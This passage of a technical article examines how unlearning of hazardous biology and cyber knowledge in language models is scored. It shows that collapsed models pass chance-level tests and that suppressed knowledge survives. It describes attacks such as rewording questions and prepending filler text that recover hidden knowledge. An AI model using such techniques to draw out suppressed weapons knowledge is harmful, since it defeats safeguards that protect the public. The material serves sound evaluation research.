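# Machine unlearning evaluations that a broken model would pass

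## What unlearning hazardous knowledge means and how it is scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen data, from a trained machine-learning model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In AI safety, this knowledge is usually information that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Researchers mostly measure success with a multiple-choice test on the subject. With four options per question, guessing scores about 25 per cent, the chance level, so they count a fall to about that level as success.

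Suppose a language model answers 64 per cent of the biology questions on such a test correctly. One team edits it so that it can no longer answer them but keeps its other knowledge and its ability to write and reason. Another team's edit damages the model so badly that it can no longer answer questions on any subject. Both models now score about 25 per cent, so the score alone doesn't show which team succeeded. A model can also score 25 per cent while still containing the hazardous knowledge.

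### What unlearning is for

Work on machine unlearning began with privacy. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. These laws let people demand that a company delete their data, even after the company has trained a model on that data.

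Researchers later applied unlearning to safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but adversaries keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Developers could instead filter dangerous texts out of the training data, but Li and colleagues objected that an adversary can put the information back by training the model further, and that most people who use a model have no say in its training data.

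An unlearning method usually works from two collections of text: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues' forget set included the research papers behind their test questions. For cybersecurity, it consisted of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub, which they found by keyword and then filtered with a second language model. They did not use the test questions in the unlearning, so the method had to remove a whole field of knowledge based on a sample of texts about it.

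For the retain set, they first collected general biology papers and ordinary programming texts. They replaced these with a general Wikipedia corpus because their method worked better when the forget and retain sets had clearly different content. As a result, nothing in the retain set protected adjacent knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge from the same field as the forget set, and the model got worse at introductory virology.

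### Untraining a dataset and unlearning a capability

The surest way to get a model that never learned something is to train a new one without it. For a large model that means paying for the whole training run again, which Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) call generally infeasible in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. Researchers also mostly start from a large pretrained model whose training data they neither control nor know in detail. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, the texts in the forget set may never have been in the training data, and nobody can say which documents produced a given ability.

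Retraining still supplies the standard of comparison, if only on paper. Write $A(D)$ for the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from a dataset $D$, write $S$ for the forget set, and write $U(A(D),S,D)$ for the model that comes out of an unlearning procedure. The classical definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Neel and others, requires that for every set $R$ of possible model weights

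$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and that the same inequality hold with the two models swapped. The definition deals in probabilities because training involves chance: two runs with different random seeds end in slightly different weights. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an observer could hardly tell the unlearned model from one that had never seen $S$.

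This definition doesn't require the model to fail on the forget set. A model retrained without three articles on influenza will still answer most questions about influenza, because its training data still includes hundreds of others. If the retrained model gets an answer right, the unlearned model should too.

Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call this goal *untraining*, which means removing the influence of particular training examples. They reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or capability, of which the forget set is only a sample. Formally, only the removed set changes. If $S^{\text{full}}$ is every example in $D$ that carries the concept, the target is $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$ instead of $A(D\setminus S)$. But if the model memorised none of the examples in $S$ and learned only the general pattern, untraining should leave it unchanged, while unlearning should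 change it a great deal.

The hazardous-knowledge test concerns the second goal, removing a capability. The worry is whether a model can help with a weapon, not whether it once read a given virology paper. Triantafillou and colleagues classify the test this way. So do Ataee and Triantafillou, who put TOFU, a benchmark built on invented biographies, closer to untraining.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should refer only to cases where the result matches a model retrained without a precisely specified dataset. They describe the hazardous-knowledge test as a measure of "capability suppression". The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since they agree that the test does not check whether a dataset was deleted. But they also point out that if the instruction is to forget how to make bombs, someone has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step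 instructions or a good deal of general chemistry as well. No dataset settles that question, and the answer determines which losses of knowledge count as the goal and which count as harm to the model.

### The three tests

Reports on unlearning hazardous knowledge commonly draw on three benchmarks.

The first is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published edition has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions serve as a proxy, asking about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard.

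To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues compared them with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested one model, Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. It scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology in one small model, but the check didn't cover the other two subjects. In chemistry, they measured hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

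Li and colleagues wrote that a high score does not mean a model is dangerous, since the model may lack the reasoning to turn facts into a working plan. They took a low score to mean that the model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That may be a reasonable inference about a model that has had no training to hide what it knows, but it is much weaker for one that has just been trained to do badly on this subject.

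MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, measures general knowledge in the same four-choice format. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, largely from practice material for real examinations. They estimated that experts would score about 90 per cent. In 2020 the versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored at chance and the largest reached 43.9 per cent, while Li and colleagues measured 83.4 per cent for GPT-4 in 2024. The early scores show that a model can also score 25 per cent because it never had the ability. Unlearning researchers usually use MMLU to measure retained capability, meaning what the model can still do outside the forget set. A handful of its subjects, such as virology and computer security, are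 closely related to the hazardous material.

Unlike these two tests, MT-Bench requires the model to write. Its 80 open-ended questions, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), cover eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding, with ten questions in each. Each question has a follow-up that the model must answer in the same conversation. A strong language model then grades the answers. In the version common in unlearning work, this judge gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10, and the tested model's score is the average. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Li and colleagues used MT-Bench to check fluency, meaning whether the model still writes coherent, relevant text.

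### Removal, suppression and damage

A fall to chance on WMDP has three possible explanations, and a cookbook with one unwanted recipe in it illustrates them.

**Removal** means that the knowledge is no longer in the weights and the rest of the model still works. It is like cutting a page out of a cookbook and burning it. The other recipes are still there, but the missing one can't be found however hard someone looks.

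**Suppression** means that the knowledge is still in the weights but the model does not show it on the test used. It is like gluing a recipe page to the one next to it. Someone leafing through the book won't find the recipe, but steam from a kettle can unstick the pages in a few minutes.

**Damage** means that the model scores low because it has lost abilities beyond the forget set. In the extreme case, called collapse, the model fails at nearly everything.

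*Erase or Hide?* (2025) estimated how much each neuron contributes to a given piece of knowledge, before and after unlearning. The results suggest that unlearning methods tend to create neurons that suppress the answer, whereas true erasure would weaken the neurons that held the knowledge. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found something similar in networks small enough to measure completely. These networks compress a list of features into a smaller internal code and then reconstruct the list. The experiment trained the output stage to stop outputting one feature and left the input stage unchanged. In a subset of the networks, restoring a saved bias term (a fixed offset in the output stage) was enough to recover detection of the feature. These networks are much simpler than language models, but they show that a network can stop outputting a feature that its weights still encode.

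Some methods deliberately aim for suppression. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and may make the model less useful, so blocking the output is more practical. A developer who serves a model only through a website may be content with that. But it is misleading for a report to present suppression as removal, and a low test score doesn't distinguish the two. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), classifies most gradient-update methods as suppression. It counts a model as having truly forgotten only if it behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set.

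More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers, and conceded that their method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The edited model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. So a single model may have lost some hazardous facts, be hiding others, and have lost harmless knowledge too. An evaluator therefore has to ask how much removal and how much damage there was, rather than which one occurred.

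### Two solutions that cost nothing to find

Li and colleagues aimed to lower accuracy on WMDP while leaving performance on tests such as MMLU and MT-Bench unchanged. Most later work uses some version of these two measures, a forget score and a retain score. Two trivial methods show why both are needed.

One trivial solution is to do nothing. Zephyr-7B, left untouched, keeps its 58.1 per cent on MMLU and its 7.33 on MT-Bench, a perfect retain result, but it also keeps its 63.7 per cent on the biology part of WMDP. The other is to destroy the model, for instance by overwriting its weights with random numbers. WMDP and MMLU then both fall to about 25 per cent, which is a perfect forget result but a failed retain result. Reporting only one of the two results would therefore let one of these models pass.

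Averaging the forgetting and retention scores doesn't help much, because full marks on one and none on the other still gives 50 per cent. Damage can also be partial. If every ability of Zephyr-7B dropped halfway to chance, the model would score about 44 per cent on WMDP biology and about 42 per cent on MMLU. The WMDP score alone would look like substantial progress in forgetting, although the edit was not specific to biology. A method has shown selectivity only to the extent that its WMDP score falls further towards chance than its MMLU score does.

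Real methods can come close to either trivial solution. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much an unlearning update changes the sensitivity of a model's parameters to three kinds of text: the forget set, adjacent material, and general text. They sorted updates into four classes, two of which correspond to the trivial solutions. An update is a "no-op" if sensitivity shifts by less than 1.5 per cent on every kind of text, and "globally destructive" if it affects general text roughly as much as the targeted field. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with WMDP as the target, three of the twelve published unlearning methods they tested were no-ops.

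## Why a broken model scores 25 per cent

A model with random weights scores about 25 per cent on WMDP because of the way evaluators turn a model's output into an answer. A model that an unlearning method has damaged gets the same score for the same reason.

### The top-letter rule

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given some text, the model computes a number called a logit for each token. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next.

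For each WMDP question, Li and colleagues gave the model a line naming the subject, then the question, the four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". They looked up the logits of four tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and counted the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. If $z_i(\ell)$ is the logit of letter $\ell$ after question $i$, the recorded answer is

$$\hat{y}_i=\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}} z_i(\ell),$$

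and the score is the share of questions on which $\hat{y}_i$ matches the answer key. They scored MMLU in the same way. The rule is cheap and repeatable, and nobody has to interpret free text.

The evaluator compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and ignores every other token. Suppose a broken model puts 99.99 per cent of its probability on a comma after every question and spreads the rest over everything else. If it generated text, it would produce a row of commas. But if C is slightly more probable than A, B and D, the evaluator records the answer C. One of the four is always the most probable, barring exact ties, so every question gets an answer.

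How often will such an answer be right? Let $q_\ell$ be the share of questions on which the model puts letter $\ell$ first, and $k_\ell$ the share on which $\ell$ is the correct answer. If the model's choice has nothing to do with the correct answer, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{\ell} q_\ell\, k_\ell .$$

When the answer key is balanced, every $k_\ell$ is one quarter, so the sum is one quarter whatever the model's preferences. A model that always picks C has $q_C=1$, so its score is C's share of the answer key. If C were correct on 28 per cent of the questions, the model would score 28 per cent.

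Chance variation hides even these small differences. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, someone who guesses at random has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{1273}}\approx 0.012,$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. About 95 per cent of the time, the guesser will land between 22.6 and 27.4 per cent. If the test's writers put the correct options in random positions, each letter's share of the key will usually fall in that range too. A score of 26 per cent could therefore come from a model that understands every question and knows none of the answers, or from one that gives the same letter whatever it reads.

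Evaluators could easily check whether a model always picks the same letter by publishing how often it chose each one, or by asking every question again with the options in a different order. Neither check would rule out a broken model whose letter choice changes erratically from one question to the next.

Li and colleagues used the phrase "near random" loosely for Zephyr-7B, which scored 31.2 per cent on biology after unlearning. That is five standard errors above 25 per cent, or about 79 more correct answers than guessing would give. If the model knows a fraction $f$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $f+(1-f)/4$, which puts $f$ at about 8 per cent after unlearning, down from 52 per cent before. This correction assumes that a model without the knowledge would score 25 per cent, which is wrong for WMDP's biology questions.

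### When the model doesn't answer with a letter

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of scoring an unlearned model on the same biology questions. Output accuracy uses the token the model would write next and accepts it only if it is A, B, C or D. Logit accuracy uses whichever of those four letters the model scores highest. Probe accuracy uses a linear probe, a small classifier trained to read the correct answer from the model's internal activations.

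In the chart of output accuracy, the evaluators assigned 25 per cent, the expected score for random guessing, to any reply that wasn't a letter, including refusals, explanations and gibberish. A broken model that wrote only gibberish would therefore score exactly 25 per cent.

Li and colleagues' method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The table splits the 1,273 questions by what Zephyr-7B wrote after RMU, and gives each group's score under the top-letter rule. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Jang and colleagues reported.

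| What the model wrote | Questions | Correct under the top-letter rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or D | 470 | 183 | 38.9% |
| Anything else | 803 | 202 | 25.2% |
| All questions | 1,273 | 385 | 30.2% |

The model failed to give a letter on 63 per cent of the questions, but the top-letter rule still recorded answers for all 803 of them, and 202 were correct. These made up more than half of the model's correct answers. If the 803 replies were counted as wrong, the model would score 14.3 per cent. Counting each as a quarter of a correct answer gives 30.1 per cent, almost the same as the top-letter score.

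The model mostly stopped replying with a letter when the question was about hazardous biology, but it usually still gave one on other subjects. On tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU, it replied with a letter 95 per cent of the time and got 59 per cent of all the questions right.

Jang and colleagues first take the 38.9 per cent as support for Doshi and Stickland's earlier suggestion that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge at the output. They conclude, however, that the answer format is probably not concealing knowledge the model still has. If the model had retained the knowledge and merely failed to output it, the correct letter should still tend to have the highest logit on the other 803 questions, and it didn't. Another possible explanation, which fits the numbers but remains a guess, is that RMU disturbed the model less on some questions than on others, and that on the less disturbed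 ones it both replied properly and kept some of its knowledge.

Jang and colleagues also turned the questions into conversations or poems, removed technical terms or replaced them with placeholders, translated the questions into other languages, and put irrelevant text in front of them. Across these versions, the share of questions on which the RMU model gave a letter ranged from 23 to 52 per cent, while its top-letter score moved only between 27 and 33 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at that score would not have noticed that the model gave a usable reply more than twice as often on one version as on another.

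The rewordings did uncover suppression in a different model, a Zephyr-7B edited with another unlearning method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). ELM also brought Zephyr-7B down to about 30 per cent, but this model replied with a letter about nine times in ten. When Jang and colleagues put a few paragraphs of meaningless Hindi placeholder text before each question, its accuracy rose to 57.3 per cent, against 66.5 per cent for the unedited model. English and Latin filler raised it to about 39 per cent. With the Hindi text in place, the probes could also read the answers from the model's activations, so the model still had knowledge that its score of about 30 per cent had not revealed.

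Neither the filler text nor the probes recovered much from the RMU model. Li and colleagues had already found that probes on RMU models did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that the method did more than hide the information. Jang and colleagues also describe RMU as more robust removal. These results are evidence against simple suppression, but they don't show whether the information was removed or the model was damaged, because a probe also fails when the activations it reads are scrambled. Jang and colleagues raise the possibility of damage for four other methods. Models trained with those methods resisted the rewordings but also did worse on tinyMMLU, so their apparent robustness may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

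### Adding "I don't know" as an option

A four-choice test gives a model no way to decline. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions and gave them to three versions of Zephyr-7B. The original model chose the new option 12.4 per cent of the time, and the version unlearned with RMU chose it 62.5 per cent of the time. The version unlearned with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), which trains a model to make the forget-set texts less likely, chose it 94.2 per cent of the time.

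On the standard four-choice test, the same NPO model scores 26 per cent, about what random guessing would get by the arithmetic above. A guesser would spread its choices over the four options, but this model avoids all of them whenever it has an alternative. The standard test offers no alternative, so the avoidance doesn't appear in the score.

The NPO model may choose "I don't know" simply because it is the only option whose probability the training didn't lower, so the choice doesn't show that the model can recognise gaps in its knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues ranked the options by how probable the model found the text of each one, instead of using the top-letter rule, so that the meaning of the fifth option would count. Four of the options are phrases about biology, which NPO makes less probable, and the fifth is an ordinary English sentence. The same experiment with harmless history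 or law questions would help to settle why the model chooses it. If the model also chose "I don't know" there, the loss would extend well beyond hazardous biology.

When Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the options and asked for free text, the NPO model wrote gibberish, which suggests damage. One reply consisted of strings of slashes and asterisks followed by a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance. The researchers call this over-forgetting, yet their caption to the examples says that NPO "effectively removes target knowledge". The gibberish is consistent with that claim, but it would look the same if the model still had the knowledge and had only lost the ability to express it.

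Their main measure has the same flaw. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers sampled from the model. This is sensible because an attacker can ask many times and needs only one good reply. But a model that produces only gibberish reveals nothing however often someone asks, so the NPO model showed no leakage at all in free text. It therefore scored better than the RMU model, which was less damaged but showed clear leakage when the evaluators sampled with high randomness.

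The multiple-choice version of leak@k has another complication. Suppose a model picks one of the four letters at random each time. The probability that at least one of its $k$ picks is correct is

$$1-0.75^k,$$

which is 68 per cent for four attempts and 90 per cent for eight. A score that rises with $k$ is therefore no evidence of knowledge in itself, since pure guessing produces the same rise. The NPO model's score, by contrast, stayed at 26 per cent for every number of attempts and every sampling setting. If the evaluators really drew a fresh letter each time, the model can't have been guessing at random. It must have been giving the same answer to a question again and again, which is closer to the constant-letter model than to an ignorant student.

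A model with low accuracy may also still have the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the RMU model picked a wrong option, but its written reply then revealed relevant information that the multiple-choice score did not capture.

### A model at chance with its weights untouched

The cases so far all involved changing the model, but *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reached chance level without changing it.

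Their method uses a small, separate classifier to decide whether each prompt concerns the forbidden subject. If it does not, the prompt goes to the language model unchanged. If it does, the system adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, so the model answers a question it can no longer process properly. Corrupting only the first number in each token's list was enough.

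Liu and colleagues set the strength of the noise for Zephyr-7B only, using 100 artificial questions written by GPT-4, and then used the same setting on every other model. On five models with 7 to 236 billion parameters, accuracy on the three parts of WMDP fell to between 23.2 and 27.0 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU changed by less than a tenth of a point. The largest, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, fell from 76.5 to 23.2 per cent on biology and stayed at 74.7 per cent on MMLU. They report that the method worked on 100 models in all, without further tuning.

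By the usual pair of scores, this is nearly perfect unlearning. But it is pure suppression, since anyone who has the weights can skip the classifier and get the original model back. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that users can reach the model only through a chat window or a programming interface, and they aim for what they call weak unlearning, which concerns outputs and not weights.

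The model scores 25 per cent because its input is noise, so the letter it ranks first has no connection with the correct answer, even though the model itself is intact. A broken model reading a clear question would get the same score. Liu and colleagues write that a successfully unlearned model should score near random guessing, and that random guessing can serve as the target when they tune the noise for multiple-choice tasks.

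That target fits badly with their own definition of unlearning, which requires the unlearned model to match, on every measure, a model that never saw the forget set. They therefore reject answering flagged prompts with a stock refusal, since a model that had never learned the subject would be unlikely to respond that way. They had no such model for WMDP, so they used guessing as a stand-in. Whether it's a good one depends on how well a model that never learned the subject would score on the test.

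### Should ignorance score 25 per cent?

People can do better than chance on multiple-choice exams without knowing the material. Some options sound implausible, and question writers often make the correct answer longer than the others because they want it to be precise.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. This rule requires no understanding of the question, yet it gets about 586 of the 1,273 questions right, compared with about 318 for random guessing.

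O'Brien and colleagues also gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 per cent. They might have seen the benchmark during training, so the researchers had included Llama 3.3, whose reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before the benchmark's release. Llama 3.3 had the highest score of the three.

These scores partly reflect knowledge as well as test-taking tricks, because a model that knows biology can sometimes see that three of the options are false and choose the fourth. The 46 per cent from the longest-answer rule is cleaner evidence because the rule uses no knowledge. But that score requires following the rule every time, and a model without the knowledge might do so only some of the time. The best available measurement comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models from scratch after filtering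 biological-threat texts out of the training data. Those models scored about 40 per cent on the full set of questions.

On biology, the unlearned Zephyr-7B scored 31.2 per cent and the models with corrupted prompts scored 23 to 27 per cent. These scores are all below the roughly 40 per cent achieved by models that had little chance to learn the material, although the comparison is rough because the models differ in architecture and training. By Liu and colleagues' definition, the target on these questions would be about 40 per cent, so their method lowers scores about 15 points too far.

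The guessing correction changes as well. If an ignorant test-taker scores $g$ instead of 25 per cent, then the fraction of answers a model really knows is

$$f=\frac{\text{accuracy}-g}{1-g}.$$

The original Zephyr-7B scores 63.7 per cent, which gives 52 per cent with $g=0.25$ and 33 per cent with $g=0.46$. The unlearned model scores 31.2 per cent, which gives a negative number with $g=0.46$. Knowledge can't be negative, so the model has lost something else as well, or at least isn't using clues that any competent reader could use.

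### Two repairs

O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller sets of questions that are harder to game.

The robust subset excludes every question that all three models answered correctly from the options alone. If the three had guessed independently, they would all have been right on about 20 questions. They were all right on 405, nearly a third of the test, leaving 868 in the subset.

The remaining questions contain some clues, because questions were removed only if all three models got them right, and those that one or two models could answer stayed in. From the reported scores, the three models averaged about 30 per cent on the remaining questions without reading them, while the filtered models, which did read them, scored 34 to 35 per cent. Chance is therefore still too low a target on the robust subset, though the gap is much smaller than before.

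The cloze subset changes the format. The model never sees the options side by side and never chooses a letter. The evaluator runs it four times on the same question, once with each option as the continuation, and measures how probable the model finds that text. For an option $a$ made up of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$ after a question $x$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

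and the option with the highest score counts as the answer. The division by $n$ is there because every extra token makes a text less probable, so longer answers would otherwise be at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the options, which left 1,076.

In the cloze format, the model can't compare the options, so it can't pick one for looking more carefully worded than the rest. The filtered models scored at about chance on these questions. A model without the knowledge should therefore score roughly 25 per cent, which makes that score a sensible target for an unlearning method.

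Neither repair detects a broken model, however. The cloze test also picks the largest of four numbers, so it records an answer to every question even when the model gives all four texts similarly low probabilities, and about a quarter of those answers will be right. The repairs make it harder for a model to score well without the knowledge being tested, but a broken model can still score as if it only lacked that knowledge.

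The flawed original questions are more useful than the cloze questions for telling an ignorant model from a broken one. On the cloze questions, both should score about 25 per cent. On the original questions, a working but ignorant model should score around 40 per cent and a broken one 25, a gap of about twelve standard errors. If an unlearned model scores 25 per cent on both versions, evaluators have reason to suspect that something other than ignorance explains its score. They could test this by giving the model only the 405 questions with obvious clues, on which the filtered models scored 49 and 57 per cent.

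A model might miss the clues simply because it has had little practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that touched on the sensitive biology. Both improved by only about 2 points on the robust subset, so a lack of practice didn't explain the difference between them. Unlearning researchers could run the same control, but the results would be harder to interpret, because extra training might also bring back knowledge that the unlearning had only suppressed.

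A score of 25 per cent on guessable questions suggests that the model has stopped using ordinary test-taking skills on this subject, but it doesn't show that the model has lost those skills everywhere. The RMU model failed to give a letter on most of the biology questions but gave one on 95 per cent of the tinyMMLU questions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr-7B scored 45.8 per cent on WMDP's chemistry questions both before and after RMU, which had targeted only biology and cybersecurity. With corrupted prompts, the loss is even narrower because it lasts only while the classifier is adding noise.

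## How unlearning damages a model

RMU and NPO have both produced models that answer biology questions with gibberish. Researchers don't intend this, but it results largely from what the training rewards. The problem is clearest in gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method.

### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\log p$. Ordinary training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that lower this loss. Gradient ascent makes the opposite changes on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write it as a quantity to minimise:

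$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $S$ is the forget set, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that gradient ascent doesn't undo training on these texts just by raising the loss that training lowered. The result of training depends on the path it took, and gradient ascent on a few of the texts doesn't retrace that path. The survey cites a proof by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that gradient ascent systematically fails to produce forgetting in overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their data.

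The loss also has no upper limit, although ordinary training can't push it below zero, which it reaches when $p=1$. The loss is 6.9 when $p$ is one in a thousand and 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million, and each further thousandfold drop adds 6.9. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, a model can keep raising the loss either by lowering the logit of the target token or by raising the logits of other tokens.

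Gradient ascent makes the damage worse by pushing hardest on the tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. If $p$ is the target token's probability, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's own logit is $1-p$. This derivative shrinks in ordinary training as $p$ approaches 1, but in gradient ascent it grows as the model forgets, from 0.1 at $p=0.9$ to 0.999 at $p=0.001$.

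Zhang, Lin and colleagues show that in a simple linear classifier, each example already unlearned still moves the weights by a roughly constant amount at every step, so the weights drift at a steady speed. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can also diverge in a network with several layers. A language model uses the same weights for many subjects, so this drift also affects its behavior outside the forget set.

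Unlearning damaged Llama-2-7B-chat in experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who used TOFU's invented biographies. They measured how closely the model's behaviour on the forget set, the biographies to be removed, matched that of a model retrained without them. When they removed 1 per cent of the biographies, the match was best at the sixth gradient step and then became drastically worse. The model also lost general ability and ended up writing gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can avoid it, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

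The damage can be abrupt. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) applied gradient ascent to Qwen-7B, which had memorised planted test strings. After 100 steps the model still produced about 87 per cent of them. After 400 steps it scored zero on all 360 probes, both in its answers and in its written reasoning. The paper treats these zeros as uninformative about whether the reasoning leaked information that the answers hid, since a collapsed model leaks nothing in either.

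Gradient ascent also pushes down the probability of every token in a forget text, including the ordinary ones. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives a simplified nine-token answer about the parents of an invented author. Only "florist", "game" and "developer" carry the facts to be forgotten. The other six include "was" and "a", which the model needs in nearly every sentence it writes.

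One fix is to bound the loss. *BLADE* (2026) trains the model to be uncertain about the next token on the forget set, and the loss's gradient becomes zero once the uncertainty reaches a chosen fraction of its maximum. This stops the loss from changing the model indefinitely, but it doesn't by itself keep the uncertainty from spreading to other subjects.

### Negative preference optimisation

NPO slows the push down instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues adapted it from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forget texts as rejected answers and does without preferred ones. With $\pi_0$ for the original model, the loss is

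$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO},\beta}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the text becomes less probable. The loss can't go below zero, unlike the gradient ascent loss. The researcher chooses $\beta$, which must be positive.

When $\beta$ is very small, NPO turns into gradient ascent. In that case $r^\beta$ is approximately $1+\beta\log r$, and the loss on one text becomes

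$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(2+\beta\log r)\;\approx\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log r .$$

The first term doesn't depend on the weights. The second is the gradient ascent loss, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, minus a constant from the original model. So in the limit the two methods have the same gradient.

For larger $\beta$ the difference is a weight on each text. The NPO gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by

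$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}} .$$

At the start $r=1$ and $W=1$, so NPO begins just as gradient ascent does. As a text becomes improbable, its weight shrinks.

| Probability of the text compared with the original model | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | NPO, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| One ten-thousandth | 1 | 0.57 | 0.0002 |

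A rough calculation shows how much slower this makes the drift. Let $s=-\log r$ be how far the log-probability of a text has fallen. Suppose that gradient ascent lowers it by one unit per step, so that $s=t$ after $t$ steps. Under NPO the speed is $W$, which is close to $2e^{-\beta s}$ once $s$ is large. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+2\beta t).$$

After 1,000 steps with $\beta=1$, gradient ascent has moved 1,000 units and NPO about 7.6.

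Zhang, Lin and colleagues study logistic regression, a simple model that sorts examples into two classes. They prove that the distance between the weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, $t$, under gradient ascent and in proportion to the logarithm of $t$ under NPO. They therefore call NPO's divergence "exponentially slower".

The proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than the model has input dimensions, and that the examples overlap very little with one another. Neither assumption fits a corpus of virology papers that share much of their vocabulary. Even under these assumptions, the model drifts more slowly but doesn't stop, because a logarithm keeps growing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues think some divergence is "perhaps unavoidable", since the aim is to move away from what training produced. In their TOFU experiments NPO was much more stable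 than gradient ascent, but the NPO model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested on biology still produced strings of slashes.

NPO slows training on a text as the model's probability of producing the whole text falls. If a model becomes 10 per cent less likely to produce each of 100 tokens, the probability of the text falls to about 0.003 per cent of its original value, because $0.9^{100}\approx 0.00003$. With $\beta=1$, training on that text almost stops, although no single token's probability has changed much. This protects the rest of the model, but it may leave most of the targeted knowledge in place.

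### RMU scrambles one layer

RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Li and colleagues chose a layer fairly early in the network. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activation there for token $t$ in the model being trained and $h_0(t)$ the activation in the original. The loss is

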